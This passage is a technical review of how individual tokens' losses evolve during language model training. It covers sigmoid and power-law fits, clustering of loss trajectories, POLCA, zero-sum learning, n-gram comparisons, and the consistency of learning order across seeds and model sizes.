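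The size and abruptness of a typical drop are also unclear. The median drop in loss was 0.815. If this is in nats, the usual unit for training loss, the probability of the correct token rose by a factor of about 2.3. Loss starts above 10 nats, so most of the fall from chance must happen outside the typical fitted drop, perhaps early in training. The median sharpness was 0.313, so the middle 80% of a typical drop takes about 14 units of the time axis. The paper doesn't give the unit for this axis, and a drop over 14 training steps would be far more abrupt than one over 14 checkpoints.

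*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and colleagues, who had rejected the idea that single tokens follow power laws. It trained OLMo 2 models on several amounts of text and recorded the loss of each validation token. The trajectories were noisy and varied widely, with no obvious common form, but power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. The million trajectories that Wang and colleagues published could be used to compare a sigmoid, a power law and a curve with two drops directly, by fitting each to some of the checkpoints and testing which best predicts the others.

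A smooth average can also arise without hidden steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a power law can come from two standard parts of language model training, the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss used here. When the correct distribution puts most of its probability on a few tokens, the learning signal shrinks as the model approaches that distribution. In their analysis, the loss therefore falls as $t^{-1/3}$, so halving the remaining loss takes eight times as many steps.

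#### Plain steps or log steps

Part of the disagreement between sigmoids and power laws is about the time axis. Wang and colleagues' formula uses plain steps. If one replaces $t-\tau$ with $\ln t-\ln\tau$, the part of the drop still to come at step $t$ is

$$1-\sigma\big(\lambda(\ln t-\ln \tau)\big)=\frac{1}{1+(t/\tau)^{\lambda}},$$

which is close to $(t/\tau)^{-\lambda}$ when $t$ is much larger than $\tau$. A token that improves in a single S-shaped step on a logarithmic axis therefore approaches its final loss as a power law on a plain one.

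The meaning of a shared pulse also depends on the axis. On an axis of plain steps, a shared pulse implies that a drop at step 100,000 takes about as many steps as a drop at step 1,000, so late learning is much more abrupt relative to the length of training so far. If each drop instead took a fixed fraction of the time up to it, the later pulse would be a hundred times wider, and no single shape would fit both. The smoothed curves of Chang and colleagues are too coarse to distinguish these cases, because near step 100,000 each straight segment covers some 40,000 steps.

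How suddenly a token seems to be learned also depends on what the vertical axis measures. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) notes the criticism that a new skill may seem to appear suddenly only because of the metric used. Plotting the loss avoids this particular illusion. If the probability of the correct token doubles at regular intervals, from one in a thousand up to a half, its loss falls in a straight line, while a graph of the probability looks flat for most of that time and then rises steeply.

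#### Arithmetic with known difficulty

The clearest evidence for steps comes from artificial data. Wang and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around after 22, as hours do after 12 on a clock. The problems had ten levels of length, and the training loss counted only the answer. The loss on a single answer typically stayed near that of a random guess, dropped within a limited interval, and ended near zero. The models learned short problems first and long ones last. Learning times were not strongly related to the size or sharpness of the drops. One pulse shape accounted for 86.3% of the signal in the aligned pulses.

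Wang and colleagues also used these experiments to test whether the mix of difficulties shapes the average curve. With equal numbers of problems at every length, the average loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law. They then made short problems much more common in both the training and validation data, and the shared pulse still reconstructed the fall in average loss. This is better evidence than they could get from natural text, because they kept the task, model and training settings the same, and nobody can set the difficulty of each token in natural text in advance.

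But the loss on arithmetic problems like these tends to fall in a single drop. Each problem has one correct answer out of 23, and a model that cannot yet solve it can do little better than guess. In ordinary text, word frequencies, common phrases and the wider context can each lower the loss on the same token, so several smaller drops are more likely, and the final loss is often well above zero. Even in the arithmetic data, many examples had no usable learning time. When Wang and colleagues compared two models trained on different mixes of difficulty, only 5,955 of 10,000 validation problems had a learning time within the recorded range for both models.

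## Grouping tokens whose losses fall together

Clustering compares whole loss trajectories, so it can capture a token that improves twice, which a single learning time cannot describe. It groups tokens whose losses rise and fall at the same checkpoints, without requiring anyone to specify in advance what those tokens share. A group's average loss is also a less noisy query for data attribution than a single token's loss. If the random fluctuations of 400 tokens are independent, their average fluctuates a twentieth as much as a single token does.

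### From a loss table to groups

Clustering requires a measure of how far apart two trajectories are. The usual one is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the trajectories at each checkpoint. The result depends heavily on whether one rescales the losses first. As an invented example, three tokens measured at ten checkpoints all start at 12 bits and have one sudden drop. P drops to 2 bits at the third checkpoint, Q drops to 2 bits at the fifth, and R drops to 8 bits at the third.

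| Pair | What they share | Distance between raw losses | Distance between normalised losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | final loss | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| P and R | time of the drop | 17.0 | 0 |
| Q and R | neither | 15.7 | 1.4 |

With raw losses, P and Q are the closest pair, so a clustering into two groups would separate the tokens that end up easy to predict from the one that stays hard. The normalised column uses

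$$\tilde\ell_i(t)=\frac{\ell_i(t)-\min_s \ell_i(s)}{\max_s \ell_i(s)-\min_s \ell_i(s)},$$

which stretches every trajectory to run between 0 and 1. P and R then coincide, and the two groups separate the early drops from the late one. To explain a stage transition, one wants groups based on timing, so normalised losses are usually the better choice.

Normalising treats R's fall of 4 bits as equal to P's fall of 10, so the table should keep the size of each fall in a separate column. It also magnifies the noise in tokens whose loss hardly changes, so these are best removed first. A single outlier can set the minimum or maximum and compress the rest of the curve. Subtracting each trajectory's mean and dividing by its standard deviation is more robust. The squared distance between two trajectories over $T$ checkpoints is then $2T(1-r)$, where $r$ is their correlation, so tokens are close if their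 losses move together. Dividing by the starting loss minus the final loss is a mistake, because it makes a token that gets steadily worse look the same as one that gets steadily better.

Euclidean distance also gives every checkpoint equal weight, regardless of how the checkpoints are spaced. In Chang and colleagues' table, about 50 of the 222 columns cover the first 1% of training, which would therefore get nearly a quarter of the weight. To study a particular transition, it makes sense to use only the columns around it.

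One can also cluster the changes in loss from one checkpoint to the next instead of the losses themselves. This emphasizes sudden changes but ignores how far apart in time they are. Two tokens whose losses drop abruptly at different checkpoints are equally distant whether one checkpoint or fifty lies between the drops. Kangaslahti and colleagues also mention using the absolute size of the change. Clustering on that would put "Dursleys" and the first "Mrs Potter" in the same group, since the induction transition changed both losses at once, though in opposite directions. This is useful for finding everything that a transition affected.

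There is good evidence that trajectories contain more than noise. Chang and colleagues compared smoothed curves from different training runs and found that a typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. However, they compared the curves on their original scale, so part of this match may come from similar final losses. Final surprisal correlated at 0.98 across runs, compared with 0.84 for age of acquisition.

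The next choice is the number of groups. K-means, a simple and common method, requires the researcher to set this number, $k$. The program starts from $k$ guessed centres, assigns each trajectory to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ groups even if the data contain no distinct groups. Wang and colleagues found that learning times spread over the whole run, with a long tail. If that spread has no gaps, k-means will cut it into slices, and the tokens in each slice will seem to have improved together.

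Density-based methods group the trajectories in crowded regions and leave the rest ungrouped. Kangaslahti and colleagues used a density-based method called HDBSCAN, which needs a minimum group size but not the number of groups. They chose a minimum of 300 for 12,600 tokens, so an ability that affected fewer than 2.4% of the tokens could not have formed a group.

A researcher can find out what a group contains by reading a random sample of its tokens in context. The tokens nearest the centre are the most typical, so reading only those makes the group look more uniform than it is.

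The groups should also be tested for stability. One can repeat the clustering with half the tokens, every second checkpoint, or a slightly different number of groups, and count how often two tokens that were grouped together stay together. This count should be compared with the count expected by chance, because large groups share many pairs by accident. Groups that merely divide a continuous range of trajectories tend to fail this test, because the data doesn't determine where their boundaries should be.

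### Principal components and gradients

Olsson and colleagues looked for shared changes in loss without grouping tokens. They picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and measured their losses at dozens of checkpoints from several models. Each checkpoint is then a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, with one dimension for each token's loss. They used principal-component analysis to find the directions in which these points vary most and kept the first two, so that each training run could be plotted as a path in two dimensions.

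The paths of models with two or more layers turned sharply in the window where induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues had defined this window by the gain from context, without using the plot, so the match in timing is informative. A turn in a two-dimensional plot of a high-dimensional path may mean little by itself, but the path of the one-layer model, which serves as a control, did not turn.

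The plot shows when the models' predictions changed direction, but not which tokens account for the change. One could identify them from the weight each component gives each token, although with raw losses, the tokens whose losses vary most will dominate. Olsson and colleagues instead compared individual tokens at the start and end of the window, and so found the changes in the *Harry Potter* paragraph.

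Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) grouped tokens by their gradients in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. The gradient of a token's loss lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. If two tokens have similar gradients, the same small change to the weights lowers the loss on both, which Michaud and colleagues take as a rough sign that the model uses the same internal mechanisms to predict them.

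Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model in their study predicted correctly and confidently, with losses below 0.1 nats. They computed each token's gradient, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and grouped tokens with small angles between their gradients into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters made sense. In most, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a consistent reason. One of the more abstract clusters contained numbers that continue a sequence, so the predicted tokens differed but followed the same rule. The researchers had no clear way to choose the number of clusters, so they tried many values.

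These clusters are computed from the finished model's gradients, so they group tokens that the model now predicts in similar ways. They don't show when the model learned to predict those tokens, and it may have learned two tokens in the same cluster at quite different times. Loss trajectories do show timing, but grouping tokens by trajectory can combine two unrelated abilities that happen to appear at the same step. Tokens that share both a trajectory and a gradient direction are therefore better candidates for a single learned ability than tokens that share only one.

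Michaud and colleagues also identified a problem for both methods. They theorize that models learn separate skills, or "quanta", one after another. In an artificial task with 500 subtasks, the loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at its own time. But when they compared models of increasing size on real text, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on several. Their clustering puts each token in one group and therefore treats every token as monogenic, which they call "likely unrealistic". They also say that there may be no separate skills, and that some of the abrupt drops may be noise, since they had only one run at each size.

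### POLCA: splitting one token's loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues designed Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) for polygenic tokens. It divides each change in a token's loss among several directions in weight space, so one token can belong to different groups along different directions.

A direction $b$ is a fixed combination of changes to the weights, such as "raise this weight a little and lower those two". If training moves the weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the loss of token $x$ changes by approximately

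$$\ell_x(\theta_{t+1})-\ell_x(\theta_t)\approx\sum_b \langle b,\nabla \ell_x(\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is the distance the weights moved along $b$. With a slope of −2 nats per unit and a movement of 0.1 units, the direction accounts for a fall of 0.2 nats. Summing these contributions over training gives the token's projected loss for that direction. POLCA also includes a correction for curvature, which made little difference to the results. The total across the chosen directions matches the full change in loss only to the extent that those directions contain the movement of the weights.

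Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the training loss had the highest curvature. At regular intervals, they added a new direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones. They dropped directions along which the average projected loss rose over the run. For each remaining direction, they dropped the tokens whose projected loss rose and clustered the trajectories of the rest.

#### Addition

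Their first test used a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew beforehand each output digit's place (ones, tens and so on) and whether the sum carried a 1 into it. Clustering the ordinary losses largely recovered the digit's place but not whether there was a carry. The table gives the largest share of carries in any cluster, and the share of clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000, by which time the ordinary loss had levelled off.

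| Trajectories clustered | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss divided among single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

If the digits are random, a sum carries into the tens place in 45% of problems and into the hundreds place in just under 50%, so the 51.4% for ordinary losses is hardly better than chance. The gap between this and POLCA's 97.3% probably overstates the method's advantage. The ordinary loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives a separate set for each of up to 50 directions, and the table reports the best cluster from all of them. Kangaslahti and colleagues also tuned the clustering settings on this task. Random directions already reach 90.2%, so much of the improvement over ordinary losses must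 come from splitting the loss at all, or from having many chances to find a good cluster.

However, random directions revealed few late breakthroughs, so the choice of direction matters for finding these. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the step at which a trajectory bends upwards most sharply, which for a falling loss is the bottom of the drop. Every trajectory has such a step, even if the bend is slight. The 35.5% therefore measures when the sharpest bends came, not how large the drops were.

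#### Wikipedia text

The second test used a model with three layers and 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 12,600 validation tokens, with a checkpoint every 200 steps. Clusters of the ordinary losses showed breakthroughs only very early in training and revealed one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun that the tokeniser had split into several tokens. The POLCA clusters changed suddenly at various later times, while the ordinary losses of the same tokens fell smoothly. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

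This is evidence that an ordinary loss trajectory can hide a sudden change, but the comparison could be fairer. The paper's description of its clustering includes no rescaling step. As P, Q and R show, clusters of raw losses partly reflect final loss. Clustering normalised losses might have found some of the later changes without POLCA.

A token's projected loss can drop suddenly while its ordinary loss falls smoothly. In that case, the model's prediction of the token improved gradually, and movement along other directions must have offset the sudden drop or lowered the loss before and after it. Claims about when tokens improved should therefore rest on the ordinary loss, while POLCA can suggest which part of the weight change was involved.

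POLCA also requires a lot of computation, because it calculates curvature repeatedly to find the directions and its approximation needs checkpoints that are close together. Kangaslahti and colleagues have tested it only on small models.

### When some losses fall and others rise

The projected losses of some Wikipedia clusters moved in opposite directions. One cluster contained appositive noun phrases, which rename the noun before them, like "a carpenter" in "Joseph, a carpenter". Another contained similar-looking phrases with other roles, such as list items. When the projected loss of one fell, that of the other rose, though usually by less. This makes sense because a model that assigns more probability to a description after a noun and a comma must assign less to a list item. Kangaslahti and colleagues had already removed every token whose projected loss rose over the whole run, so one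 group's improvement may make another worse more often than these clusters show.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of the change in single losses cancels out in the average. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in token $i$'s loss over an interval, they define destructive interference as

$$D = 1-\frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}.$$

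$D$ is 0 if all losses move in the same direction and 1 if the rises and falls cancel completely. For changes of −3, −1, +2 and +1 bits, the sum is −1 and the total movement is 7, so $D$ is about 0.86.

Mircea and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 472 million weights. In all of them, the average loss fell much more slowly after about 5,000 to 6,000 steps. Around this slowdown, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5, the loss rises by 33 bits on some tokens for every 100 bits it falls on others, and at 0.95 it rises by about 90. The average size of the change in each token's loss fell only from 0.75 to 0.5. The average loss changes by this size multiplied by $1-D$, so smaller changes account for a 1.5-fold slowdown and greater cancellation for a tenfold one. The gradients of different tokens also became more strongly opposed. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning, because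 the model can then hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

A high $D$ can occur even if groups of tokens don't compete, because random fluctuations in each token's loss would also cancel and bring $D$ close to 1. Mircea and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring changes from step $t$ to step $2t$. They found less cancellation over longer intervals, which suggests that some of it is temporary. Clustering could help separate the two explanations. If the fluctuations were random, the average loss of a large group would stay nearly flat, but if groups competed, the averages of opposed groups would move apart. The groups should come from one set of tokens and the averages from another, because clustering can also sort random fluctuations into rising and falling groups.

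A search for the data behind a transition should therefore include the tokens whose loss rose. A training text that helps one group may well harm the opposite group, and averaging over both would hide its influence.

### Saying what a group has in common

One way to characterise a group is to compare the language model with simpler models whose workings are fully known. An n-gram model predicts the next token from a table of counts. A 1-gram model uses only how common each token is, a 2-gram model also uses the token before, and so on. Chang and colleagues correlated their models' surprisals with those of n-gram models at every checkpoint. Similarity to 1-grams peaked around step 1,000, which is the word-frequency phase. The peaks for 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams followed in that order.

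The same comparison works for a single group. Suppose the group contains many cases like "States" after "United", which a 2-gram model predicts well and a 1-gram model does not. If their losses fall as the language model's predictions approach those of the 2-gram model, the group's shared feature is probably that the previous token makes the next one easy to predict. If n-gram models predict the group badly throughout, as they would a rare surname that keeps recurring in one text, the group needs a different explanation. Another candidate is how similar a word is in meaning to its context. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov et al., 2025) compares models' predictions with this measure as well as with 1- to 5-grams.

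Correlation is limited evidence here because n-gram models resemble one another. In Chang and colleagues' data, a token's frequency and its 5-gram probability had a correlation of 0.63 on a logarithmic scale. A language model could therefore match 2-gram predictions quite well without relying on 2-gram statistics.

#### Changing the statistics of the test data

A stronger test is to build data with only certain statistics and see whether the model still does well. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers first rely on simple statistics, such as the mean and covariance of pixel values, and later on more complex ones. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, using networks they had trained on ordinary images. They edited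 pictures of one class, say aeroplanes, so that the mean and covariance matched those of another, say birds. With ten classes, a network that ignored the edit would almost never answer "bird". After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network classified more than 40% of the edited images as the new class. Later in training, the networks relied less on these simple statistics.

Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the counterpart of such statistics in text. They counted 1-grams and 2-grams in Pythia's training set and generated artificial text from the counts. The 2-gram text has realistic pairs of neighbouring tokens but no structure beyond those pairs. They then measured the losses of Pythia models on the artificial text at each public checkpoint.

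The losses fell steeply, reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for 1-gram text than for 2-gram text. The rise is consistent with the models having started to use longer patterns, which the artificial text doesn't contain. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to learning from context, in which a model adapts to the text's unusual statistics as it processes the text. At later checkpoints, the largest model did predict later parts of the artificial texts better than earlier parts, but this evidence is only correlational.

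The order matches the one Chang and colleagues found, but the timing differs. Their models most resembled 1-grams after about 33 million tokens, while steps 64 to 256 of Pythia correspond to roughly 130 to 540 million tokens. Batch size and learning rate differ between the two, so only the order is comparable. The test also provides weaker evidence about longer n-grams. Losses on 3-gram text levelled off for a while without rising, and losses on 4-gram text showed no such plateau, so the evidence for the order from 3-grams upwards is mainly correlational.

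Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a way to test more complex statistics without huge tables of counts. They trained models that can represent interactions among only a limited number of tokens, which need not be neighbours, and then sampled text from these models to make "clones" of a Wikipedia dataset. Such a model with $n$ layers captures interactions among up to $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, so one, two and three layers give limits of two, three and five.

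They trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the real text and measured its loss on the clones. For the first 20 or so passes through the data, the losses on all clones were similar. After about 60 passes, the loss had stopped falling on clones with only simple interactions but was still falling on clones with more complex interactions. They extended the experiments to a collection of short stories and to models that predict the next token.

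Both studies altered only the text used for testing. They show which patterns a model relies on at a given time, which is what characterising a group requires, but not which training texts the model learned those patterns from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, notes that the strongest evidence would come from controlled changes to the training data, which researchers seldom make at realistic scale because of the cost.

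It is also unclear whether simplicity itself determines the order. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing for more study of training dynamics, suggests that models may learn frequent patterns first. The two explanations are hard to separate because every occurrence of a 5-gram includes its last two tokens, so the 5-gram can never be more common than that 2-gram. Comparing a common phrase such as "at the end of the" with a rare pair of tokens that occurs equally often would help separate them. If the model learns both at the same time, the feature the group shares is frequency rather than length.

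### Naming a group and testing the name

A reader can find a name for almost any group of tokens after looking through it. Twenty tokens from ordinary text share many features by chance, and the reader notices the tokens that fit the name and overlooks the exceptions. The remedy is to turn the name into a fixed rule and test it on tokens that were not used to form the group or choose the name.

Suppose that a group's losses fall around step 8,000, and that a sample of its tokens suggests "the first word after a comma". The rule could be "the previous token is a comma", which a program can check without any judgement. The test tokens should come from different documents. Two checks are then possible:

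- Assign each test token to the group with the nearest average trajectory, and count how many tokens in the comma group obey the rule. A share of 60% is impressive if 5% of all tokens follow a comma, but not if 55% do.
- Select test tokens by the rule alone, and see whether their losses fall around step 8,000 by more than those of other tokens with the same frequency and the same earlier loss.

A rule can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, most tokens in the group may follow a comma even though the model learns most tokens after commas at some other time, so the group's name is too broad. Anyone who changes the rule after seeing the results needs new test tokens, because the old ones were used to choose the new rule.

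Kangaslahti and colleagues partly did this with their Wikipedia clusters. They tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech. For each of the four positions, a program found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster, and a label counted as simple if it needed at most two tags. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. They then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster, and they acknowledge that the refined labels are hard to verify automatically. The 70% rule would be more convincing with a baseline, such as the number of simple labels it gives to random groups of the same sizes. The addition experiment is better evidence in this respect, because carrying has an exact definition that doesn't depend on the clusters.

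Induction also has an exact rule, which is to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This gives two predictions about new text. During the transition, losses should fall where copying gives the right next token and rise where it gives the wrong one, as with the first "Mrs Potter". Both predictions would be unlikely to hold if the name "induction" had been chosen only because it suited a few examples.

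## Checking whether the pattern holds in other runs and model sizes

A group of tokens may improve together in one training run only because of that run's starting weights or the order of its texts. Training again with a different seed is the simplest check, and it also narrows down what kind of data could explain the improvement. If a loss drops at the same step in several runs with different text orders, the particular batches just before the drop can't be the reason, because each run had different ones.

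Chang and colleagues use this argument. Many of the sudden rises and drops in their data recurred in all five runs, so they conclude that some things become learnable only once a model has reached a certain state. A drop shared across runs therefore suggests a cause in kinds of text that occur throughout the corpus. A drop in only one run might come from particular batches or from the starting weights. Their seeds changed both, so separating these causes would require runs that vary only one.

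The five runs used different seeds but the same corpus, batch size and learning-rate schedule, so agreement between them can't rule out that the schedule determined the timing.

### How much of the agreement is timing

The four measures from the section on learning times all correlate across Chang and colleagues' runs. But a token has the same frequency in every run, and frequency alone predicts some of these measures well. One can estimate how much agreement would remain without it. Let $r$ be the correlation between two runs and $R^2$ the share of variance that log frequency explains in the five-run average. If all runs have the same variance, frequency accounts for a share

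$$f = R^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{5}\right)$$

of the variance in a single run, and the correlation between what is left in two runs is $(r-f)/(1-f)$.

| Measure | Correlation between runs | Estimate with frequency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Forgettability | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Late variability | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The value for age of acquisition, the only one of the four that measures timing, drops by far the most, to 0.52. That is still well above zero, so runs probably share some timing beyond the effect of frequency. But 0.52 may be an overestimate, because the calculation removes only a linear effect of log frequency.

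The close match between whole curves from different runs raises the same question. For a typical token's curve in one run, only about 700 in a million other tokens had a closer curve in the other run than the token itself did. Frequency can't fully explain this for very common words, because "the" probably accounts for tens of thousands of the million tokens, all with the same frequency. But final loss also affects the match and differs among these tokens, so frequency and final loss together might explain most of it.

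A frequency-matched comparison would test this. Each token would be matched with other occurrences of the same word that have nearly the same starting and final loss. After standardising all the curves, one would check whether the token's curve in the first run is closer to its own curve in the second run than to those of the matched tokens. If the runs share no timing beyond what frequency and final loss explain, the token's own curve should be closer than half of the matched curves on average. If it is closer than 90% of them, that would be good evidence of shared timing. To test a particular stage transition, one would use only the checkpoints around it, since a match over the whole run may come mostly from the first few thousand steps.

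A similar problem affects Wang and colleagues' test of whether learning order holds when the training data changes. They took the arithmetic problems that had a learning time in both the run with equal numbers of problems at every length and the run with mostly short problems. For each problem, they counted how many of the others each model had learned earlier. The two counts correlated at 0.87, with more scatter among problems learned late. Length is the confounder here, as frequency is in ordinary text. Both models learn short problems before long ones, which alone could produce a high correlation even if the order within each length were random. Wang and colleagues treat only the broad order as reliable.

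### When runs agree most

In Chang and colleagues' data, the surprisals of any two runs had a correlation above 0.95 after step 1,000. The correlation peaked almost exactly when the models' predictions most resembled plain word frequencies, which is when agreement between runs is least informative. The correlation then declined slowly, reached a low as the predictions approached those of a 5-gram model, and rose again for the rest of training.

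Van der Wal and colleagues found an early peak in a different measure, the agreement between Pythia models with different seeds on multiple-choice questions. They used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. They suspect the peak came from all the models choosing the same wrong default answers. If a model picks each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of questions. So two runs with very similar loss curves and overall accuracy can still disagree on many individual questions. An answer can flip when two options have nearly equal probabilities, so comparing answers is a stricter test than comparing losses.

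They also compared the timing of changes in the weights. They used a program to assign each checkpoint to one of five states, based on statistics such as the average size of the weights, and recorded when each run moved to the next state. In the models with 160 million weights, the second move came at about step 18,000, with a spread of 800 steps across seeds. In those with 410 million, it came at about step 35,000, with a spread of 24,000 even after they left out the two runs with loss spikes. Timing that is stable at one size may therefore be much less stable at another, and one can't see this with a single run per size.

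### From 125 million to 175 billion weights

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to follow single tokens through the training of very large models. It used six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. All six had the same tokeniser and trained on the same 300 billion tokens, of which 180 billion were unique. Xia and colleagues measured 102,350 tokens in context from 50 book texts, at 18 to 36 checkpoints per model.

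They worked with perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability of the correct token, or $e^{\ell}$ with the loss $\ell$ in nats. Starting from checkpoint $j$, they fitted a straight line to each token's later perplexities:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_i}{\mathrm{PPL}_j}=\alpha+\beta\,(i-j).$$

If the p-value for $\beta$ is below 0.05, a token has an upward trend when $\beta$ is positive and a downward trend when $\beta$ is negative. A token is stagnated if it has neither trend and its first and last perplexities are both within 5% of its geometric mean over the period. For example, a token with a perplexity of 4.0 at the start, 4.2 at the end and a geometric mean of 4.1 is stagnated if its slope is not significant.

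Xia and colleagues intend this rule only as a rough guide. $i$ counts checkpoints, not steps, and the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The 125-million-parameter model has twice as many checkpoints as the 13-billion-parameter one, so a weaker trend can reach significance in it. Xia and colleagues interpret "stagnated" as "already learned", but a token that stays at a perplexity of 5,000 would also count as stagnated. The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners, punctuation and later pieces of words, which suggests that the model had learned many of them.

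The rule covers only about 60% of tokens because the other 40% fluctuate too much. After the first tenth of training, the average perplexity of the uncovered tokens rose slightly and then fell in the three smaller models, but fell or stayed level in the three larger ones. Part of this difference could come from the selection, since each model had its own set of uncovered tokens. Even so, the evidence for agreement across sizes comes from the tokens with the clearest trends.

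#### Nested and reversing trends

Tokens that had stagnated after the first tenth of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training also stayed level in the larger models, but tokens that had stagnated in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in smaller ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that a larger model's stagnated tokens roughly include those of a smaller one. Their evidence is the average perplexity of each set, which could stay level while some tokens improve and others get worse. It would be more direct to count how many of the smaller model's stagnated tokens also stagnated in the larger one.

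Xia and colleagues then picked tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first tenth of its training. In larger models, the perplexity of these tokens first rose and then fell. Tokens whose perplexity rose in the 175-billion model mostly had falling perplexity in smaller models, and their perplexity began to rise in the 13- and 30-billion models only near the end of training. Something in these tokens evidently causes a temporary rise in perplexity that reverses only with enough model size or training. The researchers looked at parts of speech and positions in the text but could not say what the tokens had in common.

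This reversal is better evidence than the upward trend in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Selecting tokens that rise in one run also picks up some that rose by chance, which makes the trend in that run look stronger than it is. The selection didn't use the larger models, so chance in the smaller model's run can't explain why their curves rise and fall together.

Xia and colleagues found no sudden transitions in what they examined, but their checkpoints could hardly have shown one for induction heads. The first checkpoints for the 13-, 30- and 175-billion-parameter models are at about 8 billion tokens, and the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form ends at about 5 billion. The trends they report also start after a tenth of training, or 30 billion tokens, long after induction heads would have formed.

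### Why the horizontal axis matters

Whether two models seem to learn a token at the same time depends on how one measures time. The table below lists the main choices for the OPT models with 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last column covers all six model sizes and gives results for average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt.

| Horizontal axis | The two models at the same point | Accuracy across sizes |
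|---|---|---|
| Training steps | the larger has read twice as many tokens | larger models ahead |
| Training tokens | both have read the same amount | larger models ahead |
| Compute | the larger has read about 1/135 as many tokens | smaller models ahead, except the smallest |
| Validation perplexity | both predict held-out text equally well on average | curves nearly coincide |

Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With the compute a 1.3-billion-parameter model uses to read all 300 billion tokens, a 175-billion-parameter model can read only about 2.2 billion. Matching the two models by compute would therefore compare a finished model with one that has probably not yet formed induction heads.

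The token trajectories of models of different sizes also largely overlapped when plotted against validation perplexity. The main exception was the rising tokens chosen from the 1.3-billion-parameter model. At equal validation perplexity, their perplexity kept rising in that model but rose and fell in the larger ones. Some of this difference may again be due to how the tokens were selected.

Part of the overlap follows from the choice of axis. Two models with the same validation perplexity have the same average loss on the validation set, so one can do better on some tokens only by doing worse on others. The average loss of a large group of tokens therefore can't differ much between the models. To show that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order, one would need to find that a group's trajectories agree more closely across sizes than those of random groups of tokens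 with the same frequencies. One could also compare the disagreement between two sizes with the disagreement between two seeds of one size. If the two are about equal, size makes no difference at that loss.

Validation loss is the best axis for checking whether two models go through the same stages, but it is inconvenient for attribution. Two models may reach the same loss after training on very different amounts of text, so the training examples for attribution have to come from each model's own steps. Late in training, the loss also falls so slowly that a small error in measuring it can shift a point by thousands of steps.

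#### The same phases at different times

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* shows that the order of learning can stay the same even when the timing differs. Michaelov and colleagues predicted the log probability that a model assigns to each word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to its context. The weight on frequency rose sharply at first, then fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and finally both levelled off. This happened in every model they tested, including Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

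Larger Pythia models generally went through these phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models trained on a different dataset, the larger model went through them later. The timing also differed across models when measured in tokens instead of steps. Pythia models train on four times as many tokens per step as the other models in the study, yet the other models generally entered the phases after fewer steps. Smaller models also moved less far from simple statistics, with the weight on word frequency falling less and the weight on 5-gram probability rising less.

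To test other architectures, Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer alongside two designs that process text differently, Mamba and RWKV. The models had 130 to 169 million weights. Each architecture was trained with six seeds, and for a given seed, all three trained on the same texts at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93.

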